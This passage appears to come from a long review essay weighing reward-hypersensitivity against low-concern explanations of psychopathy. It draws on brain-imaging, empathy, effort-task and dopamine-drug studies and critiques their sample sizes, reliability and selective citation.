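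Hosking and colleagues also reported that men with weaker prefrontal regulation of the accumbens had more criminal convictions. This finding is not fully independent of PCL-R scores, because raters take a man's criminal record into account when scoring the PCL-R. Any brain measure that correlates with PCL-R scores in prison is likely to also correlate with convictions.

### Pictures of drugs

Drugs are a good test case because psychopathic people often misuse them. If these people want rewards too much, a picture of a syringe should provoke an especially strong response in those who used to inject drugs.

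Cope, Vincent and colleagues (2014), in *Psychopathic traits modulate brain responses to drug cues in incarcerated offenders*, found the reverse in 137 prisoners, 93 of them women, who had been dependent on methamphetamine, cocaine or heroin. When shown drug-related and neutral pictures, prisoners with higher PCL-R scores responded less to the drug pictures in parts of the striatum, the cingulate cortex and the prefrontal cortex. The weaker response was linked mainly to Factor 2, which should go with a stronger response under the reward hypersensitivity explanation.

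The result is weaker in the accumbens than elsewhere. When the researchers tested particular regions and corrected for the number of comparisons within each, only the right putamen (part of the dorsal striatum) and the neighboring globus pallidus on both sides reached significance. The left accumbens showed only a trend. However, a later study that used the same kind of pictures with 54 teenage offenders largely replicated the finding.

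Cope and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people take drugs because they enjoy them, and that craving matters less to them than to other users. This is nearly the opposite of the idea that psychopathic people want rewards without especially liking them. But the prisoners' own ratings don't support their suggestion. Prisoners with higher PCL-R scores reported slightly more craving, if anything (a correlation of .16, not significant), and those with higher Factor 2 scores had been dependent on more kinds of drug.

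Another possibility is that pictures of cocaine are a weak signal of reward in prison, where seeing them doesn't lead to getting the drug. A person could ignore the pictures and still react strongly to a real chance of getting cocaine. But the pictures didn't lead to cocaine for any of the 137 prisoners, so this explains the result only if the psychopathic prisoners dismissed the pictures more readily than the others.

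Denomme, Simard and Shane (2018), in *Neuroimaging Metrics of Drug and Food Processing in Cocaine-Dependence*, objected to using neutral pictures as the comparison, because a weak response to drugs could then be part of a weak response to all rewards. They showed videos of cocaine use and of food to 105 people on probation or parole and compared their brain responses. Among those who had been dependent on cocaine, people with higher PCL-R scores had a stronger response to the drug videos relative to the food videos in the insula and the amygdala. This time the link was with Factor 1, which also predicted a stronger relative response to the drug videos in the right ventral striatum. Factor 2 was unrelated to the difference between drug and food responses.

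This preference is weaker evidence for a strong response to reward than it first appears, because part of it came from a reduced response to food. In the ventral striatum, people with higher Factor 1 scores responded less to the food videos (r = −.29), whereas a generally hypersensitive reward system should have responded more to both.

### A larger striatum

Several research groups have measured the striatum's size instead of its activity. In 2010, Andrea Glenn and colleagues compared 22 psychopathic adults with 22 others and found that the psychopathic group's striatum was 9.6% larger. In 2022, Olivia Choy, Adrian Raine and Robert Schug found a difference of about 10% between 18 psychopathic men and 18 matched men from a community sample. Raine worked on both studies. In 2017, a different group, Korponay and colleagues, published the largest of the prison studies. They scanned 124 male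 inmates and found that the accumbens and putamen were larger in those with more impulsive-antisocial traits. Age, race, IQ, drug history and skull cavity size did not explain the result.

The psychopathic traits linked to striatal size differ between studies, as do those linked to brain activity. Korponay and colleagues linked an enlarged striatum to impulsive-antisocial traits. In Glenn's sample, people with a larger striatum also scored higher on the interpersonal and affective parts of the PCL-R.

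Choy and colleagues calculated that stimulation-seeking and impulsivity accounted for about half of the relation between striatal volume and psychopathy. But both traits are items on the PCL-R, so anything that correlates with them will seem to affect the PCL-R score through them. The researchers also measured everything at about the same stage of life, so they couldn't observe which came first. The result therefore doesn't establish the excess-drive account, in which a large striatum makes people seek stimulation and this makes them psychopathic.

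Not every study found a larger striatum. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* describes one in which psychopathic people had a 13% smaller accumbens, and a putamen and caudate of normal volume but unusual shape. Another found a larger left caudate and a smaller left putamen. Total striatal volume is poor evidence for or against a theory about the accumbens, because the putamen and caudate make up most of the striatum, so the accumbens could be smaller even in someone whose striatum as a whole was larger.

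A more basic objection to using size as evidence is that a structural scan measures only the volume of tissue, which includes several types of nerve cell, supporting cells and connecting fibers. It doesn't measure how much dopamine arrives or how strongly the cells respond to it. A scan would show the same enlargement whether a person had extra cells that promote actions, which might make him more driven, or extra cells that suppress actions, which might make him more cautious.

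A large striatum might also have little to do with reward, because much of the striatum is involved in movement and habit. The striatum tends to shrink somewhat as children grow up, so a large one in an adult may be a sign that the brain matured differently.

The best evidence that striatal size and reward sensitivity go together comes from Pujara's study of 41 prisoners. Right accumbens volume correlated with psychopathy scores in much the same pattern as the ventral striatum's response to gains and losses. But the study measured that response as the difference between the responses to gains and to losses, and this difference seems to have reflected a weak response to losses.

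### Larger samples and younger people

The adult studies that found a strong response were small. Larger studies have generally found no difference, but most of them measured responses to receiving a reward, where the excess-drive account doesn't clearly predict one.

In the New Zealand brain-wave study by Dickison and colleagues, 210 of the 231 participants had usable recordings for the reward test. On each of 40 trials, they picked one of two doors on a screen, and an arrow then showed whether they had won 50 cents or lost 25. The researchers measured the reward positivity, a brain wave that appears about a quarter of a second after good news. Of the 16 correlations in the planned analysis, only the one between this wave and disinhibition had a p-value below .05. Its p-value was .02, well above the .003 threshold that the researchers set to correct for the number of tests.

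They then divided the sample into thirds and found that the least disinhibited people had the largest reward response (p = .04). They had not planned this analysis and ran many like it, so it's weak evidence that impulsive people respond less to reward. The lack of a positive correlation is more informative, because the researchers calculated that 191 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .20, so they would probably have found one as large as .30. The study is good evidence against a general overreaction to winning in disinhibited people. It doesn't test whether their accumbens overreacts to the prospect of winning, because the electrodes pick up activity mainly from the brain's surface and the wave came after the player had won.

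*An fMRI investigation of the relations between Extraversion, internalizing psychopathology*, a far larger study of adults, also found no significant relation between externalizing problems and brain activity when people received a reward. It used data on 1,050 people from the Human Connectome Project. With a sample this size, an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about −.06 to .06, so any link between externalizing problems and brain activity during reward receipt is probably tiny in the general population.

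The larger studies of reward anticipation are of young people. In *Antisocial behavior is associated with reduced frontoparietal activity to loss*, Murray, Lopez-Duran and colleagues (2022) scanned adolescents from Detroit, Toledo and Chicago. Their average age was about 16, most were Black, and many came from poor families. The 123 with usable scans did a version of the monetary incentive delay task, which the Vanderbilt group had also used. Neither antisocial behavior nor callous traits were related to the brain's response to reward. The more antisocial adolescents had a weaker response to losing in frontal and parietal regions involved in attention and self-control, especially if they were callous. These results resemble Pujara's, and those from learning tasks in which young people with conduct disorder had trouble with punishment rather than reward.

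Two details of the study make its null result less decisive. The adolescents played for points, because the researchers worried that money would mean more to the poorer ones, and points may not arouse much desire in anyone. The main analysis of anticipation also subtracted the response to winning from the response to waiting. If antisocial adolescents responded more strongly both when they waited and when they won, the subtraction would partly hide it. The Vanderbilt group had compared waiting for money with waiting for nothing, which measures the excitement of expecting money more directly. However, the separate comparison of wins with misses showed no difference either.

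The largest study of children is *Reward Processing in Children With Disruptive Behavior Disorders and Callous-Unemotional Traits* (Samuel Hawes and colleagues, 2021). It used data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which is following thousands of American children from the age of 9 or 10. Dugré and Potvin count 995 children with disruptive behavior disorders in the study and report its results by group. While anticipating a reward, disruptive children responded less than typical children in part of the cingulate cortex, whether or not they were callous. Those who were not callous also responded less in the ventral and dorsal striatum. When they received a reward, both disruptive groups responded more than typical children in the accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex.

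The disruptive children showed roughly the opposite of the adult pattern, with a weaker brain response to the prospect of a reward and a stronger one to the reward itself. If anticipation reflects wanting and receipt reflects liking, these children wanted rewards less and enjoyed them more. Their strong response at receipt also doesn't fit well with James Blair's theory of weak reward signals.

The ABCD pattern also doesn't fit the Murray results. A weak response to waiting combined with a strong response to winning should have stood out when Murray and colleagues subtracted one from the other, but it didn't. Age or the use of points might explain the mismatch, but it's still a reason not to treat the ABCD pattern as established, despite the study's large sample.

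Smaller studies of young people point in both directions:

- In *Risky Decisions and Their Consequences*, boys with serious antisocial and drug problems activated only about half as much brain tissue as other boys when they won. They were also more depressed, which could itself weaken a response to reward.
- Huang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Externalizing Tendencies on Neural Responsivity*, found the adult pattern in 29 healthy adolescents aged 11 to 14. The more callous ones had a stronger response in the ventral striatum while they waited for a reward. The link was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for externalizing behavior, so it may have come from what the two have in common.

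Jules Dugré and colleagues pooled studies of antisocial young people and adults in a 2020 meta-analysis. They found no overall difference between antisocial people and others in the brain's response to reward, but antisocial people had a weaker response to punishment in one part of the cortex. They urged caution because they had few studies. The lack of an overall difference in response to reward could also mean that stronger responses in some antisocial groups canceled out weaker ones in others.

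### Why the results conflict

Age might explain why the results differ, since most positive results come from adults and most negative ones from young people. The reward system changes a lot during adolescence, and a weak response at 10 could become a strong one at 30. But the adolescents in Huang's study were only slightly older than the ABCD children and had the adult pattern. Researchers would need to scan the same people in childhood and again in adulthood to find out whether the response reverses.

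Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) may matter more than age. In a 2014 review of studies of reward anticipation, Michael Plichta and Anouk Scheres found that among healthy people, the more impulsive ones had a stronger response in the ventral striatum, but people with ADHD, who are very impulsive, had a weaker response than people without it. In some studies of antisocial adolescents, more than 60% of the participants had ADHD, whereas the Vanderbilt study and Bjork's used healthy volunteers.

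This would explain why volunteers and young patients give opposite results. It would also undermine the use of volunteers to study psychopathy, because the relation might reverse among people with serious problems. The prison studies suggest that it doesn't always reverse, since Geurts and Hosking both found strong accumbens responses in psychopathic offenders. But the severity of participants' problems varies greatly between studies. Only ten of the adolescents in Murray's sample had ever been diagnosed with conduct disorder or the milder oppositional defiant disorder.

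There may also be more than one kind of callous person. Dugré and Potvin describe a study in which callous young people responded weakly to reward if they had led fairly sheltered lives and strongly if they had grown up with problems such as poverty, divorce or foster care. The study measured heart activity rather than brain activity. If the pattern is real, studies of prisoners would tend to find a strong response and studies of comfortable schoolchildren a weak one, and both findings would be correct.

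The simplest explanation, though, is that most of the studies were too small, so they missed real effects or exaggerated the ones they found. Researchers would need nearly 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .15.

The low reliability of fMRI measures is another reason to suspect that chance inflated the Vanderbilt group's main fMRI correlation of .63. Maxwell Elliott and colleagues found in a 2020 meta-analysis that the same person's brain responses on common fMRI tasks differ a great deal from one session to the next, with an average reliability of about .4 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The highest correlation one should expect between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the accumbens response has a reliability of .4 and a psychopathy questionnaire has .8, that is √(0.4 × 0.8) = .57. The Vanderbilt group's correlation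 was higher than this, although the accumbens response may be more reliable than average.

The same calculation makes null results weaker evidence against the excess-drive account. A true correlation of .30 between the underlying traits would appear as only about .17 in the data. Murray and colleagues, with 123 adolescents and strict corrections, would probably have missed it. Of the studies here, only the Connectome and ABCD studies are large enough to detect an effect that small with any confidence, but the Connectome study measured responses to receiving a reward rather than anticipating one, and the ABCD study scanned children. No study of that size has tested whether impulsive-antisocial adults respond more strongly to the prospect of a reward.

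### The charge of selective reporting

Some critics think the whole search for a psychopathic brain rests on a selective reading of the evidence. In a 2021 paper asking whether the psychopathic brain is an "artifact of coding bias", Jarkko Jalava, Stephanie Griffiths, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and Emma Alcott compared the results of structural brain scan studies, all of which used the PCL-R, with how later reviews reported them. Null results made up a much smaller share of the findings in the reviews than in the original studies. Jalava and colleagues concluded that brain abnormalities in psychopathy seem more consistent than they are, and that courts in particular should not rely on them.

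Functional studies of reward have also been summarized inconsistently. Pujara's 2014 paper found no overall difference between psychopathic and other prisoners. The abstract of Pujara's dissertation, two years later, describes the finding as increased activity in response to financial gains "among psychopathic individuals". Cope and colleagues cite the paper's positive correlation within the psychopathic group, while Dugré and Potvin cite the paper as an exception to the idea of a strong response to reward. Denomme and colleagues describe the ventral striatum of adults with psychopathic traits as "consistently" more sensitive to rewards. Someone who read only one of these summaries would get the wrong idea of how settled the matter is.

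Leaving out null results is not always a bias. A whole-brain study tests dozens of regions, and nobody had predicted a result for most of them. A reviewer who discusses the amygdala but skips the visual cortex may be sticking to the theory. This is a fair defense of some of the omissions that Jalava and colleagues counted, but it doesn't justify leaving out null results for the accumbens, where the theory makes a definite prediction and a null result counts against it.

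One can also accept the criticism of the reviews without rejecting the original studies, since a selectively cited finding may still be true. The remedy for selective citation is to pool all the results, including null ones. Dugré's meta-analysis was an attempt at this for reward, and its result was negative. But meta-analyses of brain scans usually rely on the locations reported in each paper, so they can't fully correct for results that researchers left out.

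Larsen goes further and doubts that psychopathy is a useful concept at all. The brain evidence can't settle that, because some people lie, exploit and rob their friends much more than others do, and their behavior would still need explaining if their brains had nothing unusual in common. But if this behavior has several causes among high scorers, an average over all of them could easily hide a group whose problem is an excessive appetite for reward.

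## Whether people with impulsive-antisocial traits still care about others

The full version of the excess-drive account also requires that the person still cares about the people he hurts. Researchers have come closest to testing this with empathy questionnaires and with brain scans of people looking at injuries. On these measures, people whose traits are mainly impulsive-antisocial look roughly normal, at least outside prison. People with strong affective-interpersonal traits do not, and offenders with high PCL-R scores usually have both kinds of trait.

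### Knowing, sharing and concern

"Empathy" can mean several things that don't always occur together. When the man who took the rent money meets his friend, he may see that the friend is frightened, which psychologists call cognitive empathy. He may also feel some of the fear himself, which is affective empathy. And he may want the friend to be all right, perhaps badly enough to put the money back, which is concern and corresponds to the weight c in the rent-money formula.

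Understanding other people's feelings doesn't guarantee caring about them, since a swindler needs cognitive empathy to deceive people. Caring also doesn't require sharing those feelings much. An experienced nurse may feel little of each patient's pain and still work hard to relieve it. Sharing a feeling can even get in the way of helping, because the easiest way to stop feeling someone's distress is to leave. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (Decety, Chen and colleagues, 2013) cites research on young children in which the most empathic ones were easily upset by other people's distress but also good at controlling their emotions, so they wanted to help instead of being overwhelmed. Impulsive-antisocial people tend to control their emotions poorly, so they may not help as much even if they share other people's feelings as much as anyone does.

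The excess-drive and missing-caring accounts differ on whether people with these traits are concerned about others, but most studies measure whether they recognize or share others' feelings. Recognizing feelings is the least informative measure, since someone who cares about nobody may still understand his victims perfectly well. In *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, prisoners judged emotions from people's eyes, and their scores were almost unrelated to Factor 1 (a correlation of .02) and not significantly related to Factor 2 (.13). *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* (Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies that used tasks such as recognizing or regulating emotions, and found no relation between performance and psychopathy. By contrast, *Understanding empathy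 deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses that found deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy, with slightly larger deficits in affective empathy.

### Empathy in each dimension of psychopathy

On the dimensional version of the excess-drive account, low empathy should go with callousness alone. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* (Campos, Rocha and Barbosa, 2023) summarizes meta-analytic evidence that comes fairly close to this. Meanness, the callous component of Patrick's scheme, had a clear negative relation with both cognitive and affective empathy, while disinhibition had smaller relations with both. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025), a newer meta-analysis of 14 studies and 5,328 people, found that psychopathy had a stronger negative relation with affective empathy than either narcissism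 (−.13) or Machiavellianism (−.29), a personality trait of cynical manipulation. But that result is for psychopathy as a whole, not for its separate traits.

Campos and colleagues also collected their own data from 515 adults, who filled in questionnaires online. The table gives the correlations between each trait and empathy, followed by standardized regression coefficients, which estimate the same relations after adjusting for sex, age, alexithymia (difficulty recognizing one's own emotions) and the other two traits.

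| Trait | Cognitive empathy, correlation | Affective empathy, correlation | Cognitive empathy, others held constant | Affective empathy, others held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanness | −.38 | −.42 | −.38 | −.53 |
| Disinhibition | −.31 | .01 | −.03 | .28 |
| Boldness | .19 | −.27 | .22 | −.03 |

Disinhibited people shared other people's feelings about as much as anyone else did. Compared with equally mean people, they shared them more. Most of that change comes from the overlap between disinhibition and meanness, which correlated at .52. With only those two traits in the calculation, the coefficient for disinhibition is

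β = (r(D,E) − r(M,E) · r(D,M)) / (1 − r(D,M)²)

where D is disinhibition, M is meanness and E is affective empathy. The correlations give (.01 + .42 × .52) / (1 − .52²), or about .31, close to the published .28. Disinhibited people tend to be mean as well, and mean people share fewer feelings, so the plain correlation hides a tendency in the other direction.

This is weaker support for the excess-drive account than it seems, because it is partly circular. The meanness scale partly measures low empathy, so holding meanness constant means comparing people who already have about the same level of empathy. It would be surprising if the remaining traits still had a large negative relation with empathy. The plain correlation of .01 is better evidence because it describes disinhibited people as they are, without adjusting for meanness.

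Campos and colleagues later fitted an exploratory model in which the relation between disinhibition and affective empathy was only .06. That model treated empathy as a cause of the traits, so it didn't compare people of equal meanness and doesn't contradict the .28.

None of these figures measures concern for others. The affective empathy score is based partly on questions about emotional contagion, the tendency to catch other people's moods. Someone who panics whenever others panic would score high on those questions without being of any help to them.

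These volunteers also differ greatly from prisoners. Their average meanness score was 9.5 out of a possible 57. Eisenbarth and colleagues cite findings that self-report measures of affective-interpersonal traits share less than 3% of their variance with clinicians' ratings of the same traits, which is a correlation below about .17. Most people who describe themselves as callous on a questionnaire may therefore not be those a PCL-R rater would consider callous.

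### Brain responses to injuries

Brain scans don't rely on manipulative people to describe themselves. When most people see someone get hurt, activity rises in the anterior insula, a region of cortex folded deep within the side of the brain, and in the middle of the cingulate cortex. Both regions also respond to one's own pain.

In *Neural responses to others' pain vary with psychopathic traits*, Seara-Cardoso, Viding and colleagues (2015) scanned the brains of 46 men from the community as they viewed photographs of hands and feet, half of them in painful situations. To keep their attention on the pictures, the men pressed a key to identify each as a hand or a foot. Affective-interpersonal and impulsive-antisocial traits each had little relation to the brain's response when analyzed separately. When the researchers held the other dimension constant, men with more affective-interpersonal traits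 responded less to the painful pictures, and men with more impulsive-antisocial traits responded more. In the anterior insula, the positive relation was equivalent to a partial correlation of about .36. Men with more impulsive-antisocial traits also made relatively more mistakes on the painful pictures, possibly because the injuries distracted them.

An earlier study of children with conduct problems found the same opposing pattern in part of the cingulate cortex. With callousness held constant, this region responded more to other people's pain in children with more symptoms of conduct disorder.

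The weakness in the questionnaire results is worse here. The two dimensions correlated at .66 among the 46 men, so holding one constant removes 44% of the variation in the other. Seara-Cardoso and colleagues warn that it is hard to know what the remainder measures. The weaker insula response in men with more affective-interpersonal traits would also not be significant on an ordinary two-tailed test (p = .07).

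The proposed explanation for the stronger response is that some people behave antisocially because they lack concern for others and some because they overreact to threats, and controlling for callousness leaves mostly the second group. Someone who reacts strongly to everything will react strongly to a crushed finger, and may also be especially likely to start a fight. The stronger response may therefore be alarm rather than sympathy. Activity in the insula and cingulate can't distinguish the two, because these regions respond to almost any event that stands out, including a threat to oneself.

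The pattern may not hold among prisoners. Decety and colleagues scanned 121 male prisoners while they looked at similar pictures and imagined the injuries happening to someone else. The anterior insula responded less in men with higher Factor 1 scores (r = −.27) and in men with higher Factor 2 scores (r = −.25). The researchers didn't report Factor 2 with Factor 1 held constant, but the formula above gives an estimate. If the factors correlate at the usual .5, the coefficient for Factor 2 is (−.25 + .27 × .5) / (1 − .5²), or about −.15. This estimate is small and could easily be zero, but it gives no sign of the stronger response seen in the community sample.

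### Empathy on request

Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of psychopathic offenders and a comparison group as they watched videos of hands hurting or caressing other hands. *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking* reports that the offenders' insula and cingulate cortex responded less than the comparison group's, but the difference shrank when the researchers asked everyone to empathize with the people in the videos. Supporters of the excess-drive account might like this scanning result best.

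The researchers also recorded participants' brain activity while they experienced the same things themselves, to check whether watching pain produced a pattern similar to feeling it. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* reports that the offenders showed less overlap than the comparison group when they simply watched, but a similar amount when they followed the instruction. They seemed able to share other people's pain, but only when asked to. The same source calls this interpretation somewhat speculative because the evidence is purely neural. Brain activity does not show whether the offenders would have helped the person whose hand was hurt.

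The study is hard to reconcile with the excess-drive account. Nobody offered the offenders a reward while they watched, so a strong drive to pursue one can't explain their weak response.

Decety's experiment also complicates the encouraging evidence about ability. The prisoners there received instructions too, but the most psychopathic men still responded less when they imagined someone else in pain. One difference is that their instruction, "Imagine that these situations are happening to someone else", didn't ask them to feel anything. The experiment also had no condition in which the men just looked at the pictures, so the instruction may have reduced the deficit without removing it.

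When the same men imagined that the injuries were happening to them, the insula response was stronger in the most psychopathic group than in the least psychopathic one. This suggests a less hopeful explanation of Meffert's result. An offender asked to empathize with a stranger whose hand is being hurt could imagine the pain in his own hand, which he seems to do well. His scan would then look nearly normal even though he felt nothing for the stranger. Decety and colleagues suggest that imagining one's own pain could be a first step in therapy toward reacting to other people's.

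*Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing*, one of the few studies to measure concern itself, suggests that callous people have a deficit that instructions don't remove. Participants looked at pictures of hands and feet in painful situations and concentrated either on how intense the pain would be or on how concerned they felt. The researchers measured the late positive potential, a brain wave that is larger when people keep paying attention to something emotional. More callous people had a smaller wave only when they concentrated on their concern. They also reported less concern. If callous people merely needed a reminder to care, their responses should have been most normal when they were told to concentrate on their concern.

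### When harm is rewarding

Decety's scans also produced a result that neither account predicts in its simple form. While imagining someone else in pain, the most psychopathic prisoners had a stronger response in the right ventral striatum than the least psychopathic ones. The response rose with Factor 1 scores (r = .21). Decety and colleagues write that it did not rise with Factor 2 scores, but their results table lists a slightly larger peak for Factor 2 than for Factor 1 in almost the same place, so the finding can't be attributed to callousness alone.

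These men's reward systems responded to pictures of other people in pain, such as a finger caught in a door. If they were merely indifferent to that pain, their reward systems should not have responded. Hypersensitivity to rewards doesn't explain the response either, because a picture of someone in pain isn't a reward. Decety and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people may find other people's distress pleasant or exciting.

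That would make c negative in the rent-money formula. With c = −0.2, a harm of 8 and no risk, the total is +1.6 even when the man gains nothing, so he hurts someone.

Either account can be extended to explain pleasure in other people's misfortunes. Healthy people's ventral striatum sometimes responds to such misfortunes too, so most of us may feel a little of this pleasure. On the missing-caring account, concern for others normally suppresses it, so people without that concern feel it more. On the excess-drive account, an oversensitive reward system strengthens it, in line with the Vanderbilt researchers' proposal that aggression might be rewarding in itself.

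The evidence for pleasure is weak, though. The ventral striatum is more closely tied to wanting than to liking, and its response doesn't show what the men felt. The correlation of .21 accounts for less than 5% of the variation between prisoners. In its favor, *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* notes that another study linked activity in the same region to core psychopathic traits in a similar setting, and Decety's group had earlier seen aggressive adolescents' ventral striatum respond to other people's pain.

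Lucy Foulkes and colleagues (2014) asked people more directly what they enjoy. Those with more psychopathic traits reported enjoying callous treatment of others more and kindness less, a pattern the researchers called "inverted" social reward. In a reaction-time task, people with stronger interpersonal psychopathic traits also responded relatively faster for social rewards than for money. This is consistent with a liking for admiration, rather than with the idea that only money, sex and drugs excite psychopathic people.

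The reduced enjoyment of kindness matters most here, because a generally oversensitive reward system should make kindness more enjoyable too. The excess-drive account can explain why enjoyment of kindness falls while enjoyment of other rewards rises only by assuming that kindness had little value for these people to begin with, which is the central claim of the missing-caring account.

### Working for somebody else

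People can enjoy kindness and still be unwilling to make an effort to be kind. Patricia Lockwood and colleagues (2017) measured this willingness by letting people choose whether to make a physical effort to earn a reward, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for another person. Most people were less willing to make a large effort for someone else than for themselves. The least willing tended to have more psychopathic traits, although the participants were ordinary volunteers, not offenders.

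This kind of task can separate the two accounts better than most because it measures a person's own gain and someone else's against the same effort. Suppose a hard squeeze of a handgrip takes effort that counts as 6 and earns a prize worth 10. A person makes the effort for himself if 10a − 6 is positive, and for someone else if 10c − 6 is positive. The weights a and c below come from the rent-money example.

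| | For himself | For someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (a = 1, c = 1) | +4 | +4 |
| Strong appetite (a = 1.5, c = 1) | +9 | +4 |
| Low caring (a = 1, c = 0.3) | +4 | −3 |

A person with an excessive appetite for reward should work unusually hard for himself and about as hard as anyone else for other people. A person who cares little about others should work normally for himself but refuse to work for them. Lockwood's finding that people with more psychopathic traits do less for others seems to fit the second pattern. This comparison assumes that everyone finds effort equally unpleasant, and a person who found it more unpleasant would do less for himself as well as for others.

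### Whether being able to care is enough

Some researchers now treat the ability to empathize and the motivation to do so as separate components of empathy, as *The validation of a Mandarin version of the Empathy Components Questionnaire* explains. Eisenbarth and colleagues describe a "motivational framework" that applies the distinction to psychopathy. In this view, psychopathic people can pay attention to others' emotions, and do so when they have a reason to or are told to, but otherwise chronically lack the motivation.

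A defender of the excess-drive account can argue that if these offenders can respond to strangers when asked, their problem isn't a missing part of the brain, and they may respond to their friends without being asked. The scanning studies all used the hands and feet of strangers. Many decent people feel little for a stranger's hand in a short video, and nobody has shown that these offenders would be equally unmoved by a brother in the hospital. The empathy deficit itself is also in some doubt. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* cites a review by Larsen and colleagues that found no consistent evidence of one.

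The reply is that the dispute was about motivation from the start. The weight c is how much the friend's eviction matters to the man as he stands in front of the drawer, with no researcher telling him to empathize. If he could care but doesn't, c is low, even if he would show empathy in a scanner when told to. A man who is chronically unmotivated to consider other people's feelings very nearly fits the missing-caring account.

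The missing-caring account seems right to the extent that the lack of motivation is constant. It would fail if the motivation disappeared only when a prize was in view, because the prize would then be the cause. The offenders in Meffert's study responded weakly to videos that involved no prize, so the missing-caring account is better supported for men who are both callous and impulsive. People who are impulsive and antisocial but not especially callous, including many whom clinicians would call secondary psychopaths, appear to share other people's feelings normally. The questionnaires and scans don't rule out that they also care about others normally.

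A modified effort task could test whether people with impulsive-antisocial traits still care about others. Researchers would need to recruit people with high Factor 2 and low Factor 1 scores, have them work for a close friend instead of a stranger, and on some trials offer them a tempting prize that they could get only by making the friend worse off. If excess drive explains their behavior, they should work as hard for the friend as other people do when there is no prize, but take the prize more often than others when it is offered.

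## Drug effects, patients and animal experiments

A correlation between impulsive-antisocial traits and a strong response to reward doesn't show that the response makes people hurt others. To test that, researchers have to change the drive or the reward and see whether behavior gets worse. They have done this with drugs in healthy volunteers and with food pellets in rats. Doctors have also changed the drive unintentionally, by prescribing drugs that imitate dopamine to patients whose social motives were presumably ordinary.

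### Money for shocks

In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) let healthy volunteers earn money by giving a stranger electric shocks. They first gave 43 people 150 mg of levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, and 43 others a placebo, without telling anyone who had taken which. They then adjusted the strength of a shock to each person's wrist until it was mildly painful.

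About an hour after taking the drug, each volunteer began making 172 choices between a smaller sum of money with fewer shocks and a larger sum with more. The money was always for the volunteer, but the shocks were for him in half of the choices and for an anonymous stranger in the other half. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the experimenters carried it out.

Leaving out an adjustment for loss aversion, the model of these choices is

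ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where ΔV is the value of switching to the other option, Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ is the person's aversion to harm. Someone with κ = 0 would accept any number of shocks for more money. ΔV is zero when Δm/Δs = κ/(1 − κ), so that ratio is the price he puts on one shock. Each person has one κ for his own pain and another for the stranger's.

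On placebo, people demanded about 10 pence more per shock to hurt the stranger than to hurt themselves. On levodopa, this difference was no longer detectable, and people chose to give the stranger an average of ten more shocks over the session. A general tendency to press keys doesn't explain the change, because pressing a key increased the harm in half of the choices and reduced it in the other half.

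This is weak experimental evidence that more dopamine can make people more willing to hurt someone for money. Levodopa's effect on the gap between the two κ values was barely significant (p = .04), and its effect on the number of shocks people chose was not significant (p = .08). The drug didn't significantly change either κ value individually.

The pattern also isn't quite what the excess-drive account predicts. If levodopa had made money more attractive, people should have accepted more shocks themselves too. Suppose a man charges 34 pence for a shock to himself and 44 for one to the stranger. If his appetite for money rises by half, both prices fall by a third, to about 23 and 29 pence. The gap narrows, but only because both prices fall by the same proportion. Levodopa had no detectable effect on the price people put on their own pain, so it seems to have weakened a special concern for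 the stranger instead of making people greedier.

Crockett and colleagues offer two explanations. First, people may be cautious because they are unsure how much a shock hurts someone else, and dopamine may reduce that uncertainty. People normally take longer to decide when the pain is someone else's, and levodopa reduced this delay, which supports the first explanation. Second, people may feel relieved when they see that the shocks are for the other person, and dopamine may strengthen the response to safety. Gray would have counted that relief as a kind of reward, so the second explanation is closer to the excess-drive account.

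The researchers also tested citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin, and its effect was larger. It raised the price of a shock to oneself from 35 to 60 pence, and of a shock to the stranger from 44 to 73 pence. The doses of the two drugs can't be compared directly, but dopamine is not the only chemical that affects how much people will do for money.

Levodopa also affects more than appetite for reward. People usually have trouble learning to act to avoid a punishment, or to hold still to get a reward. In *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, an experiment with 90 volunteers, levodopa made learning to act depend less on whether reward or punishment was at stake. The researchers attribute this to a shift in the balance between different forms of control. A similar shift could change how people trade money against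 pain without making money more tempting.

### Sharing with dopamine blocked

If dopamine drives selfish behavior, blocking it should make people more generous. Soutschek, Burke and colleagues (2017), in *The dopaminergic reward system underpins gender differences in social preferences*, tested this with amisulpride, an antipsychotic that blocks dopamine receptors. According to CNN (2017), 56 men and women decided whether to share or keep money. On placebo, the women shared more than the men. On amisulpride, the men became more generous, as the excess-drive account predicts, but the women became more selfish.

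Philippe Tobler, one of the researchers, told CNN that the dopamine system encodes value in both sexes, but that women put more value on sharing and men on keeping the money. He thought the difference was probably learned. In a separate brain-scanning experiment, the women's striatum was more active than the men's during generous decisions.

On this view, an overactive dopamine system would make a kind person kinder. The drug's effect shows the same gap in the excess-drive account as the enjoyment of kindness does.

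Other drug studies are less consistent. *Toward a Unifying Account of Dopamine's Role in Cost-Benefit Decision Making* cites two experiments in which levodopa made people more selfish, one with men only and one with both sexes. But pramipexole, which stimulates dopamine receptors, had much the same effect on women as amisulpride, which blocks them. In *Enhancement in dopamine reduces generous behaviour in women*, women on pramipexole became less generous overall by one measure, although there was weak evidence that their generosity fell less steeply toward people they knew less well.

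The review suggests that generosity might be greatest at a moderate level of dopamine, so either drug could reduce it. Alternatively, amisulpride might act mainly on the receptors that restrain dopamine cells, and so raise dopamine instead of blocking its effects. Either idea may be right, but together they make the theory hard to test, because researchers could explain almost any result with one or the other.

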